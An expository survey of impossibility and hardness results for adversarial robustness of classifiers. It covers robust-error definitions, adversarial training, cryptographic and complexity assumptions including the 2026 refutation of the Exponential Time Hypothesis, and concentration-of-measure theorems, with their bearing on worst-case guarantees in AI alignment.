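# Is adversarial robustness achievable in principle? Impossibility and hardness results, and what they mean for worst-case guarantees in AI alignment

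## What adversarial robustness means and what could make it impossible

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make a machine-learning model err. Usually it is a slightly altered version of an ordinary input that the model handles well. In the best-known case, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, took a photograph that a neural network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and shifted each pixel value by 0.007, about one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file. They shifted each value up or down, whichever they computed would raise the network's error. The two pictures look the same to people, but the network labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

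A model is adversarially robust if nobody can make it fail by choosing its input. Engineers have been trying to build such models for more than a decade with only partial success, so theorists have asked whether the difficulty lies in the engineering or in the problem itself. Their theorems depend on stated assumptions, some of which were found to be false in the autumn of 2026.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, care about worst-case behaviour because a single rare input can cause a capable system to do irreversible harm. Ordinary testing may never include that input. Some alignment proposals, such as relaxed adversarial training (in which the adversary describes a class of bad inputs without producing one), require a system that never behaves unacceptably. A proof that nobody can build or check such a system would be strong evidence against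 these proposals.

### Two definitions of robust error

Let $D$ be the distribution that ordinary inputs come from, $f(x)$ the true label of an input $x$, and $h$ the classifier. The standard error is the share of inputs that $h$ gets wrong as they come:

$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[h(X)\neq f(X)\big].$$

The definition of robust error depends on the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make. The size of a change is measured by a norm. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it is the largest change to any single coordinate, and in the $\ell_2$ norm, it is the ordinary Euclidean length. These two sizes can differ greatly when there are many coordinates. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker who changes each by 0.01 makes a change of size 0.01 in $\ell_\infty$ but about 0.55 in $\ell_2$.

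Most experimenters then use what one might call the constant-prediction definition. An input counts as an error if, anywhere within the radius, the classifier departs from the label of the original input:

$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[\exists z,\ \|z\|\le\varepsilon:\ h(X+z)\neq f(X)\big].$$

Under the true-label definition the classifier has to be right about the changed point itself:

$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[\exists z,\ \|z\|\le\varepsilon:\ h(X+z)\neq f(X+z)\big].$$

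With $\varepsilon=0$, both formulas give the standard error, and neither can fall below it for larger $\varepsilon$, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. The two are easy to mix up. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) uses the true-label version in its introduction and the constant-prediction version in its formal definitions.

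The choice of definition can change which classifier counts as robust. Suppose inputs are single numbers whose true label is "positive" from 0 upwards and "negative" below. Half of all inputs are 0.05, half are −1, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.1. A classifier with its threshold at 0 matches the true label everywhere, so its true-label robust error is zero. But the attacker can move 0.05 to −0.05, which changes the prediction from "positive" to "negative", so the constant-prediction robust error is 50%. A classifier with its threshold at −0.5 predicts "positive" everywhere within 0.1 of 0.05 and "negative" everywhere within 0.1 of −1, so its constant-prediction robust error is zero. But its prediction at −0.05 is wrong, so its true-label robust error is 50%.

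The definitions agree whenever no ordinary input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point with a different true label. That is safe to assume for the panda, because one brightness step does not turn a panda into a gibbon. It is less safe for the large radii that some theorems need. An impossibility theorem under the constant-prediction definition may hold only because two classes lie close together, in which case even a classifier that is always correct fails to be robust. Such a classifier is always robust under the true-label definition, so any impossibility theorem for that definition has to start from a classifier that already errs somewhere. Experimenters have a practical reason to prefer constant prediction, because they can measure it with the labels they already have. The true-label definition requires true labels for every altered picture, which nobody has.

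Both definitions concern whether a bad change $z$ exists. Cryptography is relevant to the separate question of whether an attacker could compute it in a feasible time.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The obvious remedy is to train on the attacks. In the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017, adversarial training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\,X+z,\,Y)\Big],$$

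where $Y$ is the label of $X$ and $L$ is the loss, a smooth measure of how wrong the model is. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the change within the radius that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the trainer's. A training program alternates between them. For each batch of examples it takes a few gradient steps in $z$ that raise the loss, pulling $z$ back whenever it strays outside the radius, and then takes one step in $\theta$ that lowers the loss on the altered batch. The label stays fixed while the input moves, so the method trains for constant prediction.

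Training may not find the inner maximum, because a deep network's loss has many local peaks as a function of $z$ and gradient steps climb one that may not be the highest. Training therefore reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a network can learn to resist the attack used in training and still fail against a stronger one. A certificate, meaning a proof that the model's answer does not change within a given radius of a given input, requires an upper bound, which is harder to compute. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues reported that the best defence then known, Madry and colleagues' method, had an accuracy of under 50% on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes) against $\ell_\infty$ changes of the order of 0.01. The best undefended networks classified more than 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

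### Four explanations

Why did every known classifier fall to attacks? Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. The data would suffice, but the computation needed to find the classifier from them is intractable.
4. Nobody has yet found the right algorithm.

Non-existence and lack of data are information-theoretic limits, which hold no matter how much computation is available. Intractability is a computational limit, which applies only to algorithms that run in a feasible time. Getting past an information-theoretic limit requires changing the task, for instance by accepting a smaller radius or gathering more data, but an algorithm may be able to avoid a computational limit by making better use of a particular problem's structure.

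The case that robust classifiers cannot exist comes from geometry. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues modelled images as a smooth function of Gaussian noise and showed that in such a model no classifier withstands fairly small changes to the noise. Bubeck and colleagues replied that human beings seem to classify pictures robustly and with a low error rate. This works as an existence proof even if it is close to automatic, since the "true" label of a photograph is whatever people say it is. People are physical systems that assign stable labels to photographs, so a robust classifier exists for changes too small to see, and a geometric theorem that ruled it out would have to rest on a poor model of photographs.

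Against the lack-of-data explanation Bubeck and colleagues proved a theorem. Suppose a learner faces one of a known family of tasks, and that for each of them some classifier in a finite set $\mathcal F$ has robust error at most $\delta$. Then a number of examples of the order of

$$\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log|\mathcal F|$$

is enough to reach robust error $\delta+\delta'$. The learner goes through every classifier in $\mathcal F$, works out for each the share of training examples on which an attacker could win, and keeps the classifier with the lowest share. A classifier that is much worse than this will look good on $n$ random examples only with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $n$. That is why $n$ has to keep pace with the logarithm of the number of candidates and no more. The authors extend the argument to infinite families, including data that a neural network generates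 from random noise, by covering the family with a finite net of representatives.

If there are $2^d$ candidates, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in an input, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, but its running time grows with $|\mathcal F|$ itself. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 coordinates, so the list would have $2^{3072}$ entries, a number with 925 digits. The procedure amounts to adversarial training with both optimisations done exactly. Bubeck and colleagues also constructed a learning task on which they proved that no algorithm in one broad class can close the wide gap between the data a robust learner needs and the time this procedure takes.

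Only one of the four explanations can hold for a given task and radius, but different tasks may well have different explanations. The list also treats the existence of a robust classifier as a yes-or-no question, while much of the later theory is about what robustness requires. A robust classifier may exist only with higher error on unperturbed inputs, or only as a far larger network than ordinary accuracy requires.

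### What counts as evidence of hardness

To support the third explanation, one has to show that a problem is computationally hard. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that complexity theory lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds unconditionally. Researchers therefore argue from assumptions. According to Bubeck and colleagues, one can either derive a problem's hardness from an established conjecture or prove hardness outright for a restricted kind of algorithm.

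The classic example of a derivation is a proof of NP-hardness. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. A standard problem in NP is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Checking one setting is quick, but $n$ variables have $2^n$ settings. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one shows how to translate any 3-SAT formula into an instance of it. NP-hardness is of limited use in learning theory because it concerns the worst instances, such as a network built to encode a hard formula. Training data are random draws from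 a distribution, and NP-hardness leaves open whether typical draws are hard.

Statistical query (SQ) algorithms are the most relevant restricted class of algorithms here. An SQ algorithm submits a function $\psi$ with values between 0 and 1 and receives the average of $\psi(X,f(X))$ over the distribution, with an error of at most $\tau$. It never sees individual examples. One query might estimate the share of inputs that are cat pictures with a bright top-left corner. Anyone with about $T/\tau^2$ examples can simulate $T$ such queries. Many standard methods fit the SQ model, including stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks by following an average slope. An SQ lower bound shows, without relying on any conjecture, that every SQ algorithm for a problem needs too many queries or too much precision.

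The weakness of the SQ model is that it does not cover all algorithms. If the label of a string of bits is the parity (odd or even) of a hidden subset of them, SQ algorithms need exponentially many queries, but an algorithm given noise-free examples can treat them as linear equations and find the subset by elimination. Bubeck and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the only known exponential gaps between SQ and other algorithms came from solving equations over finite fields. Lattice methods have since done better than SQ bounds allow on some noise-free problems with real-valued data, so an SQ bound is best read as strong evidence about the algorithms people actually train with and somewhat weaker evidence about all algorithms.

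Cryptographic assumptions address the worst-case drawback of NP-hardness, since a cipher is useless unless random keys are hard to break. The most basic assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on a typical output. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product seems hard. Basically no problem has been proved to be hard in this way, as benwr (2026) notes in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*. Digital signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do. They let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody without the key can forge one. In the theory of backdoors, which are hidden changes to a model that let whoever knows a secret alter its output, a signature can serve as the trigger.

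Learning with errors (LWE) is a more specific assumption. Suppose the modulus is 17 and the secret is the pair (3, 5). Someone publishes the coefficients (4, 7) and the value 14. The exact value is $4\cdot3+7\cdot5=47$, which leaves remainder 13 on division by 17, and the publisher has added an error of 1. A second equation might have coefficients (2, 9) and value 16, where the exact remainder is 0 and the error is −1. Without the errors, anyone could find the secret from the two equations with school algebra. With errors and hundreds of unknowns, elimination multiplies and adds up the errors until the answer can't be recovered that way. In general, the task is to recover a secret vector $s$ from a random matrix $A$ and $b=As+e \bmod q$, where $e$ is small. Cryptographers call this a lattice problem because solving it means finding a nearby point in a regular grid of very high dimension.

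Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is the most ambitious of these tools. It scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell which one a scrambled version came from. It can hide a lot inside a program that anyone may read, which is why it appeals to theorists who study backdoors. There is less evidence for iO than for the other tools. The construction from well-studied assumptions relies in part on a problem that a large quantum computer would solve in polynomial time, and lattice-based constructions have needed newer assumptions that cryptographers do not yet understand well.

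### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT, but it would not establish how much longer than polynomial time the problem takes. To get a more precise lower bound, theorists used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It holds that for some constant $c>0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps on the worst formulas with $n$ variables. Exhaustive search takes $2^n$ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about $1.618^n$. ETH was the conjecture that such improvements must stop at some base greater than 1. A stronger version, SETH, holds that this base approaches 2 as the conditions in the formulas get longer.

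Both are false. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and at Anthropic found subexponential algorithms independently of each other. According to Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm handles a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ conditions of any fixed length in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{\,O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

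The fraction multiplying $n$ in the exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the running time eventually drops below $2^{cn}$ for every $c$. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies' results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Simpler arguments followed quickly. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one of them, an elementary 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

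The exponent shrinks very slowly relative to the number of variables, $n$. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms taken to base 2, it is still about $0.66n$ for a formula with $2^{100}$ variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. No computer could store a larger input, so the refutation makes no existing network easier to attack or certify.

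It makes the premise false in any theorem that some task takes time $2^{cn}$ "assuming ETH". The conclusion may still be true, as Computational Complexity points out, but it is an open question again. NP-hardness theorems are unaffected because they rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, if P ≠ NP, and a running time of $2^{n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}}$ outgrows even $2^{n^{0.99}}$. The same goes for other theorems that assume only the absence of polynomial-time algorithms, while SQ lower bounds need no hardness assumption. Outside machine learning, the standard argument that one cannot find $k$ mutually connected points in a network of $n$ much faster than by trying all groups of $k$ no longer holds. In robustness theory, the result mainly affects statements of exactly how long a certifier or a learner must run, and has much less effect on whether it can run in polynomial time.

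The new method also does not extend to the rest of NP. The best algorithms for Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman problem still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ and $2^n$ steps, because translating these problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow estimates that a subexponential algorithm for everything in NP would require solving 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, which is much faster than anyone has achieved.

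The episode should still lower confidence in conjectures whose main support is that many clever people have failed to refute them. In the 2016 post, Fortnow granted that nobody could be completely sure of SETH, but thought a disproof unlikely in the near future. Two other popular conjectures were refuted in the same month as ETH. They concerned the time required to find three numbers in a list that sum to zero (3SUM) and to compute all shortest paths in a network (APSP). Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing them two years earlier, and published that draft in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For both, he cited failed attempts to refute them and his own opinion. He had a further reason to believe P ≠ NP, which he found more compelling, because a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would yield one for every problem in NP. The two refuted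 conjectures had each been tied to only 15 or 20 other problems. This difference doesn't prove P ≠ NP, but it is a reason to put more weight on a robustness theorem that assumes only P ≠ NP than on one that assumes a precise exponent in a running time.

### Where lattice assumptions stand

The methods that broke ETH were soon applied to lattice problems. On 21 November 2026 the cryptographer Nigel Smart circulated *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote under his prompting. It attacks structured LWE, in which the coefficients follow an algebraic pattern that shortens keys and speeds up computation. The attack rewrites the equations as a network of yes-or-no constraints and applies the contraction theorem from the preprints on ETH, so the result is conditional on that theorem. In the basic case, the secret consists of zeros and ones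 and each error is one of $W$ consecutive integers. The running time is then subexponential if $\log W$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, which means the noise must be very narrow. The paper does not claim a practical attack or give a key size at which the method would overtake existing ones.

Slightly subexponential attacks on LWE are older than this. Ducas, Engelberts and Loyer (2025), in *Wagner's Algorithm Provably Runs in Subexponential Time for $SIS^{\infty}$*, trace the claim to Kirchner and Fouque's 2015 work on LWE with narrow errors and many equations. A month before ETH was refuted, Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples*, gave an algorithm for unstructured LWE in certain ranges of modulus and noise, with running time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$. This doesn't affect robustness theorems that assume LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm.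 Nor does it contradict cryptographers' common stronger assumption that LWE takes at least $2^{n^{c}}$ steps for some $c$ between 0 and 1, because $n/\ln\ln n$ eventually exceeds $n^{c}$ for every such $c$.

Quantum computers are a greater worry, at least for structured lattices. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves some structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is a little worse than polynomial. A group of cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The speed-up appears as the degree $n$ of the algebraic structure grows, but the main deployed standards fix $n$ at 256 and gain strength in another way. The attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest standard keys. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice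 cryptography results*, likewise advises users to change nothing for now. Anthropic reported no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) would have been more damaging, because its method, if correct, would also solve unstructured LWE. Within two weeks of its release in August, another preprint claimed to prove that the algorithm cannot work. At the end of November, CIRG took Anthropic's findings as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems are secure against quantum attack. A backdoor or hardness theorem based on unstructured LWE is therefore better supported than one based on structured LWE, and both still hold against classical attackers.

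In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies' unreleased models had led researchers to mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, but said that the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. How much such a discovery affects a robustness theorem depends on how specific the theorem's assumption is. A theorem that assumes a particular problem is hard no longer supports its conclusion if that problem turns out to be easy. If the theorem needs only some one-way function or some signature scheme to be secure, its conclusion holds as long as at least one candidate remains secure.

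## Attacks that high dimension makes unavoidable

The claim that no robust classifier exists rests on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region that holds at least half of the probability, where "close" is relative to the distance between typical points. Much the same is true of smaller regions, such as the set of inputs that a useful classifier gets wrong. If inputs come from such a space, a classifier that errs on 1% of them has an error near almost every input.

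### How a 1% error comes close to every input

The simplest case is the standard Gaussian distribution, where each coordinate is an independent bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $E$ be a set with probability $\mu$, and let $E_t$ contain every point within Euclidean distance $t$ of it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, state the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality as

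$$\Pr[E_t]\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+t\big),$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a single bell-curve variable falls below $a$. The two sides are equal when $E$ is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. As *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, half-spaces are the sets that grow least when one widens them.

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of such inputs in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, expanding the error region by a distance of 2.33 raises its probability to at least $\Phi(0)$, or 50%. Expanding it by 4.65 raises its probability to at least 99%. A typical input has length $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, so an attacker who can change inputs by about 8% of their length can turn 99% of them into errors, whatever the shape of the error region.

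If the classifier errs exactly on the half-space where the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, the attacker only has to raise that coordinate by a few units, because for most points it lies between −2 and 2. Nearly all of a typical point's length of 55 comes from the other 3,071 coordinates, which the attacker can leave alone. The inequality does not depend on the dimension. In two dimensions the same step of 4.65 would be nearly four times the length of a typical point, which is only about 1.25.

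Lowering the error rate improves robustness only slowly. At an error rate of one in a billion, half of all points still lie within a distance of 6.0 of an error. Under the true-label definition, only a classifier with no errors avoids this vulnerability.

The choice of norm matters too. In the half-space example, the attacker crosses the boundary by making a large change to one coordinate, which is also large in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If the boundary ran diagonally across all the coordinates, changing each by 0.084 would move the input a distance of 4.65, but a classifier's errors need not lie behind such a boundary. The inequality therefore gives little information about attacks like the one on the panda, which change every pixel by a tiny amount.

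### Theorems that start from an existing error

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which the geometry is known exactly. The inputs are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with gradient steps that stayed on the sphere, so the true label never changed. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

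Gilmer and colleagues proved their theorem by applying isoperimetry to the unit sphere. If a classifier has error rate $\mu$ in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)/\sqrt n$. For one error in ten million in 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.23. They trained 60 networks of three designs and found that all of them were close to the limit.

Errors on the spheres are still avoidable. Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that a robust classifier for the task is easy to write down, since it only has to measure the length of the input. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with quadratic units that learned a perfect solution from 50 million points. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which separates the spheres perfectly only if all 500 of its axes end between them. When they trained it on one million points, 325 axes ended outside that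 gap, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. Errors on random points were this rare because each point mixes all the axes, so their faults average out. An attacker can still cause errors by moving along a single bad axis.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument does not depend on spheres or Gaussians. They use the concentration function $\alpha(b)$. To define it, take any set of probability at least one half and widen it to include every point within distance $b$; $\alpha(b)$ is the largest probability that can remain outside. Suppose a classifier's error region $E$ has probability greater than $\alpha(b_1)$. If at least half of the probability lay further than $b_1$ from $E$, widening that half by $b_1$ would leave at most $\alpha(b_1)$ uncovered. Since $E$ has greater probability than that, the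 widened half would overlap $E$, which contradicts the assumption. Hence more than half of all inputs, by probability, lie within $b_1$ of an error. Widening this set by $b_2$ shows that all but at most $\alpha(b_2)$ of the probability lies within $b_1 + b_2$ of an error.

What they assume about the data is that $\alpha$ falls quickly. It does for the sphere, the Gaussian, the uniform distribution on a cube and the group of rotations. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetry on rotations to networks with random weights. It also falls quickly for every product distribution, meaning one with independent coordinates, if distance is the number of coordinates that the attacker changes. With $n$ coordinates and error rate $\mu$, an attacker who may change $b$ of them can reach an error from a share of inputs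 of at least

$$1-\frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu}.$$

With 3,072 coordinates and a 1% error rate, changing 128 coordinates is enough to cause an error on half of all inputs, and changing 169 is enough for 99%. A training set of $m$ independent examples is also a draw from a product distribution, so the same reasoning covers attacks on training. An attacker who replaces roughly $\sqrt m$ examples with other correctly labelled ones can make an unlikely bad outcome, such as an error on one chosen input, almost certain.

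### Theorems that apply even to a perfect classifier

Under the constant-prediction definition, an attack succeeds if it moves the input into a region with a different label, even if the classifier makes no errors. Fawzi and colleagues assume that a smooth generator turns $d$ independent Gaussian numbers into a picture, meaning that moving the numbers by a distance $t$ changes the picture by at most $Lt$. Any classifier then divides the Gaussian space into regions, one for each label. If no label covers more than half of the space, then by isoperimetry most points lie near a boundary. For more than 80% of pictures, a change of size at most $2L$ switches the label. After normalisation a typical picture has length at least $\sqrt{d-1}$, so this change is small if $d$ is large and $L$ is not. Many of these changes also work on two accurate classifiers at once, which would explain why an attack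 on one network often works on another.

Fawzi and colleagues computed their bound for CIFAR-10 using a trained generator with $d=100$. It implies that changes of at most 10% of a picture's norm can fool any classifier on a quarter of the pictures. Changes of 0.2% were enough to fool the adversarially trained network they tested on a quarter of the pictures. If the generator is a fair model of the pictures, the theorem does not rule out a classifier fifty times as robust as that network.

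Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the generator and treated images as points in a cube with sides of length 1. They assume that no class is too dense anywhere. If $U$ is the highest density of a class relative to the uniform distribution, and the classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of the cube, then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

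$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a misprint in the original exponent, and the corrected version is used here. With $U=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the probability is 99.3%, even though the diagonal of the unit cube in 3,072 dimensions is about 55.

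This conclusion depends on a strong assumption. By the same isoperimetric inequality, two classes that each fill a tenth of the cube cannot be more than about 1.02 apart, so even the correct labelling is fragile. The guarantee from Shafahi and colleagues is also weak for $\ell_\infty$ changes. They note that some regions of the cube expand almost as slowly as the bound allows, so a better proof could not strengthen the guarantee much.

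### Does limiting the attacker's computation help?

All of these theorems show that a nearby error exists, but an attacker still has to find it. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, report that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found polynomial-time attacks for product distributions that change only a vanishing share of the coordinates. Because the coordinates are independent, an attacker can fix the first few, fill in the rest at random many times and estimate how often the result is an error. The attacker then goes through the coordinates in order and changes one only where that clearly raises the estimate. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends polynomial-time attacks to any error rate of at least one over a polynomial in $n$.

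Other distributions allow a defence, and Garg and colleagues built one from digital signatures. They start with any task and a classifier that an attacker can fool by changing a few bits. They attach to each input $x$ a signature of $x$ and the public key that checks it. They write the key in an error-correcting code, so that a small change cannot turn it into a different key. The new classifier gives the old classifier's answer if the signature is valid and reports tampering if it is not. An efficient attacker who alters $x$ would have to forge a signature for the altered version. An attacker with unlimited computation can try every signature until one passes, and the total change remains small because the signature is very short compared with the input.

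Garg and colleagues get such short signatures by assuming one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. The refutation of ETH rules out such functions only if a circuit of size proportional to the input length can compute them. The construction would also work with functions that take $2^{k^c}$ steps to invert on $k$-bit inputs, for some constant $c>0$, so the refutation has little effect on the result.

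Some systems, such as a car reading a traffic sign, have to give an answer and cannot report tampering and stop. For these systems, Garg and colleagues give a second construction, in which positive inputs carry many copies of a valid signature and negative inputs carry many copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers "positive" if any copy is valid. An efficient attacker can neither forge a signature nor damage every copy while staying within the allowed radius. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one valid copy on each negative input, which raises the error rate from zero to 50%.

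Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If unlimited attackers defeat some learning method noticeably more often than efficient ones do, and a computer can efficiently draw examples and check distances, then NP is hard on average, which is a stronger statement than P ≠ NP. A computer can quickly check whether a given input lies within the radius of $x$ and gets a label other than $y$, so the question of whether such an input exists can be translated into a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when the attack can succeed. Random examples then produce formulas that have solutions more often than efficient algorithms can find them. Combining many such formulas widens the gap until almost all the combined formulas have solutions and efficient algorithms find almost none. It follows that if P equals NP, limiting the attacker to polynomial time gives no protection in any task of this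 kind.

The signature tasks are artificial, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether a natural task such as image classification can have a similar gap. Gradient attacks routinely find errors in ordinary image networks, so those networks currently lack this kind of protection.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) gives a general framework for separating whether adversarial examples exist from whether an attack can find them. Each data point has an "escape energy", the smallest change that carries it to the decision boundary, and the share of data below a given energy measures how much is vulnerable. Whether an attack reaches the boundary also depends on the information it gets along its path. An attack may therefore be inefficient at finding failures even when many are nearby, and one that succeeds may do so partly because its path happens to point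 the right way. Huang describes the theory's scope as structural rather than algorithmic, so it mainly provides terms for describing such cases.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

Bubeck and colleagues' reply that people classify photographs robustly does not contradict Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the classifier already has an error region. But Fawzi and colleagues acknowledged that if human vision is robust, natural images do not come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. Bubeck and colleagues suspected that a realistic generator would need a very large $L$.

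Pal, Sulam and Vidal turned this reply into a theorem. A class is localized if nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension $n$, staying below $Ce^{-an}$ for constants $C$ and $a>0$. (Their term is "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.) As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise it, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, at a rate that depends on the perturbation radius. A stronger condition, which also requires the classes to be well separated, guarantees that one exists.

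Shafahi and colleagues' bound quickly becomes useless as a class becomes more localized. Suppose a class uniformly fills a cube with sides of length 0.5 inside the 3,072-dimensional unit cube. Its density is $2^{3072}$ times the uniform density on the unit cube, so the bound is vacuous until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 26, nearly the smaller cube's diagonal of about 28.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure localization in three image collections. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and computed the box's volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average class had a volume of about $e^{-0.80n}$ at 32 by 32 pixels and $e^{-2.91n}$ at 96 by 96. At 32 by 32, Shafahi and colleagues' bound is vacuous for any change smaller than about 28, half the cube's diagonal. Successful attacks typically needed changes of 0.01 per pixel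 or less, or about 0.55 in total at that resolution.

The exact rates are not very reliable. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers flipped, cropped and filtered only 300 original photographs of each kind of seed to make at least 30,000 images per class. A box around 300 photographs and their variants may be far smaller than the class it represents. The direction of the result is still plausible, since neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated and most points in the cube look like static.

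Even if the theorems do not apply to photographs, high-resolution networks can be easier to attack than low-resolution ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three collections, and compared the most robust network at each resolution. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures.

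There is good reason to doubt that this reflects a limit on all classifiers. On the food photographs, the best 64 by 64 network withstood changes of about 0.018 per pixel before 90% of attacks succeeded, while the best 256 by 256 network withstood only 0.009. But a classifier for the larger images could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to the smaller network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combination would withstand about 0.018 per pixel, though it might be less accurate because averaging discards detail. The networks' weakness at high resolution therefore seems to come from their design or training. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether architecture or the geometry of the data is mainly responsible.

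Shafahi and colleagues had reached a similar view using enlarged handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They replaced each pixel with a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels and proved that the change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of $b$, as does the length of the image vector. Extra dimensions of this kind therefore don't make robustness harder to achieve in principle, yet networks without adversarial training became much easier to fool. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have nearly as many coordinates. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, which they attribute to the greater complexity of the images.

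On ordinary MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues measured how far a real network was from any purely geometric limit. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A trained network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3 from the digits. As far as geometry is concerned, a network with the same error rate could therefore be about five times as robust.

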